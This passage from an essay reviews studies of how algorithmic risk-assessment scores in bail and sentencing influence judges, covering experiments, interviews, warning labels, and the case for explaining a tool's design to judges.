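A score can also change how a judge interprets other facts. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, describes an experiment with 340 judges. Each judge read one of four versions of a case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively rich or poor and whether the file included risk information.

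The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the richer defendant and more likely to lock up the poorer one. Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty normally makes a defendant seem less blameworthy, but that a judge thinking about risk may see it as a sign of future crime. The study used a single hypothetical written case, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain.

The experiment didn't test whether knowing more about the tool would have helped. It might have helped if the tool already counted facts linked to poverty, such as unemployment, because a judge who knew this would have a reason not to count poverty again when she read the rest of the file. But if she believed that poor defendants were riskier than the score implied, learning the tool's inputs might not change her mind.

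Experiments with lay people have found modest effects too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in one study changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but people still did much worse than the algorithm alone. The advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race for high-risk defendants.

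### Do warnings help?

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the written warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on in *Loomis*. In their study, 878 Americans with jury experience decided on bail in fifty past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed how likely participants thought defendants were to reoffend and how confident participants felt, but didn't change whether they granted bail or make them better at identifying the people who did reoffend.

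Plainer wording made almost no difference, and neither did telling participants that the machine's predictions weren't very accurate. When the researchers then combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the advice less, but they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth.

These participants were not judges, who have legal training and may hear thousands of cases. Even so, the result shows why a warning can't replace an explanation. Someone told only that a tool is unreliable can't know which of its predictions to reject. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that explanations would work, because participants who learned a relevant fact about accuracy decided much as before.

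### What judges say about scores

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44 per cent of those assigned to bail hearings there, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the counties. Many of the judges knew the scores had flaws, and they used the scores only when it suited them.

Some judges had thought carefully about a tool's inputs. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old with a tiny amount of crack cocaine and a high score. She rejected the tool's recommendation of strict conditions because the score reflected a long criminal record. In another case, a defence lawyer asked her to release a man with a low score who had allegedly used a gun with an extended magazine. She had earlier complained that the tool ignored weapons, and she detained him. In both cases she had a specific reason to think the score left something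 out.

Other judges used scores for reasons that had little to do with what the scores measure. Judge Brown said he looked for the reasons behind a high score, but that the number was most useful when he had no time to read the file. Judge Hall said he sometimes cited a score to justify releasing someone a victim wanted locked up. Several judges feared news coverage if a person they released hurt someone, but they faced no similar criticism for detaining a person who would have caused no trouble.

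Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews support the claim of selective use better than the claim of punitiveness, since Hall used scores to defend leniency and Garcia ignored one to be less strict. Judges may also be wrong about how often they follow the tool. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 per cent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. In Utah, however, judges who were given the report released only 28 per cent of the defendants it recommended for release.

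### The missing experiment

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 trains judges in a tool's design or explains that design to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, which mainly covers research from 2010 to 2025, doesn't describe one either. They say researchers still know little about why judges override scores or why some do it better than others, and that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

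The closest real example is Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014 after training its judges, magistrates and staff on the standards for release and detention and the role of risk assessment. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* describes a study of more than 60,000 cases by the research organisation MDRC. Money bail became less common, while missed court dates and new crime didn't increase. But MDRC measured the tool together with related policy changes, so its results don't show what the training contributed. The description also comes from the tool's funder.

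*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 field experiment in selective college admissions, tested a design choice more directly by varying which of two equally defensible scores reviewers saw. The experiment can show whether a developer's choice affects the final decision, but not whether explaining that choice would change the decision.

| Study | Whose decisions | What differed | What it can tell us about |
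|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County and Utah trials | Commissioners and judges | PSA report or none | Seeing |
| Virginia and Kentucky studies | Judges | Introduction or use of scores | Seeing |
| Skeem and colleagues | 340 judges | Risk information or none, and the defendant's wealth | Seeing |
| Green and Chen | Lay people | Algorithmic advice or none | Seeing |
| Engel and Grgić-Hlača | 878 lay people | Warnings about the advice | Being warned |
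| College admissions experiment | Admissions reviewers | Which of two scores appeared | Seeing |
| Anwar and colleagues; Angelova, Dobbie and Yang | Judges | How often or how well judges departed from the tool | Use after seeing |
| Esthappan | 27 judges | Nothing, since these were interviews and observations | Use after seeing |
| Mecklenburg County | Judges and magistrates | Tool and policy changes together, after training | Seeing, perhaps mixed with understanding |

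A trial of whether understanding a tool changes judges' decisions would be harder to run than the one in Dane County. Staff there could give a commissioner the report in one case and withhold it in the next, but a judge can't forget her training between cases. Researchers would have to train some judges and not others, which takes many more judges. The way a trial assigns cases can also affect the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges and data from Dane County to examine how judges' responsiveness to a tool can bias estimates of its effect.

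Researchers would also have to measure more than how often judges follow the tool. In the invented results below, all 200 defendants have a score of 5. Half missed court because they were in hospital, and half skipped it on purpose.

| What judges receive | Bail set for the hospital group | Bail set for those who skipped court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| The score and a general warning | 45 | 55 | 100 |
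| The score and an explanation of what it counts | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The warning and the explanation reduce bail by the same amount overall, but only the explanation helps judges tell the two groups apart. A study that reported only the totals would not show this difference.

### Why judges use scores selectively

In both trials, the report moved about one decision in 17, on net, towards the recommendation. If a score changes few decisions, explaining it may also change few, which weakens the case for every judge to understand design choices. An explanation could affect more cases only if it persuaded judges to give scores more weight or gave them information they could use in other ways.

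Many departures may also come from aims that the score leaves out. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the Virginia results as evidence that proxies cause difficulty when a sentence has several purposes. A judge who thinks a young man deserves a second chance won't change her mind when she learns how the tool weighs his age. An explanation of the tool also wouldn't protect an elected judge from criticism in the newspapers.

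The same evidence fits the opposite explanation, that judges use scores selectively because they don't know what the scores mean. A judge who can't tell whether "high risk" refers to flight or to any missed date, or whether it means a 35 or a 75 per cent chance, has no principled way to decide when to rely on the score. She may well follow it only when it agrees with her. One of the judges Esthappan interviewed found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, as one might expect from someone unsure how to read the middle of the scale.

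Anwar and colleagues' findings on criminal history could support either explanation. Most tools already count a defendant's record. If a judge raises bail because of that record without knowing that the score includes it, she counts it twice, and explaining the tool to her might stop her. But if she knows the score includes the record and thinks it deserves more weight, explaining the tool would change nothing. Half the variation in how often judges followed recommendations was unrelated to any judge characteristic the researchers recorded, and differences in what judges knew about the tool might account for some of it.

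In Esthappan's interviews, judges who could list a tool's flaws still used it when they were short of time, which is some evidence that ignorance doesn't fully explain why judges rely on these tools. But knowing that a tool has flaws is different from knowing what it predicts or who set its threshold. Judge Garcia's two decisions suggest that this more specific knowledge can matter in individual cases, though nobody checked whether those decisions turned out well.

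*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas can often reproduce a judge's decisions, but that the formulas differ from judge to judge. It suggests using these formulas in judicial training. A judge who compared her formula with the tool's could find out whether she was counting facts that the tool had already counted.

### Adopting and reviewing a tool

Understanding a tool may matter more when a court decides whether to adopt it or reviews how officials use it. A bail judge has only a few minutes for one defendant, while a court adopting a tool can take months, call experts and ask for a different target or threshold. Its choice will also affect every later case. Dane County learned from its trial that people with low and high failure-to-appear scores missed court dates at similar rates, which no commissioner could have discovered in a single hearing.

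This is a reasonable inference, but researchers haven't tested it either. None of these studies compares courts that understood a tool when they adopted it with courts that didn't. They also don't directly examine judges in hiring or negligence cases, who rule on how someone else used a tool. A judge can ignore a bail score, but if a job applicant argues that a less discriminatory model was available, the judge has to decide whether that is true.

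The field studies do show that a reviewing court should examine not only the tool but also how judges use it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes a warning from the Virginia study that reducing bias in the scores won't necessarily reduce "bias in use". Even if a tool passed every fairness test, judges could still override its release recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. To check for this, the court would need records of each recommendation, each decision and the reasons for any departure.
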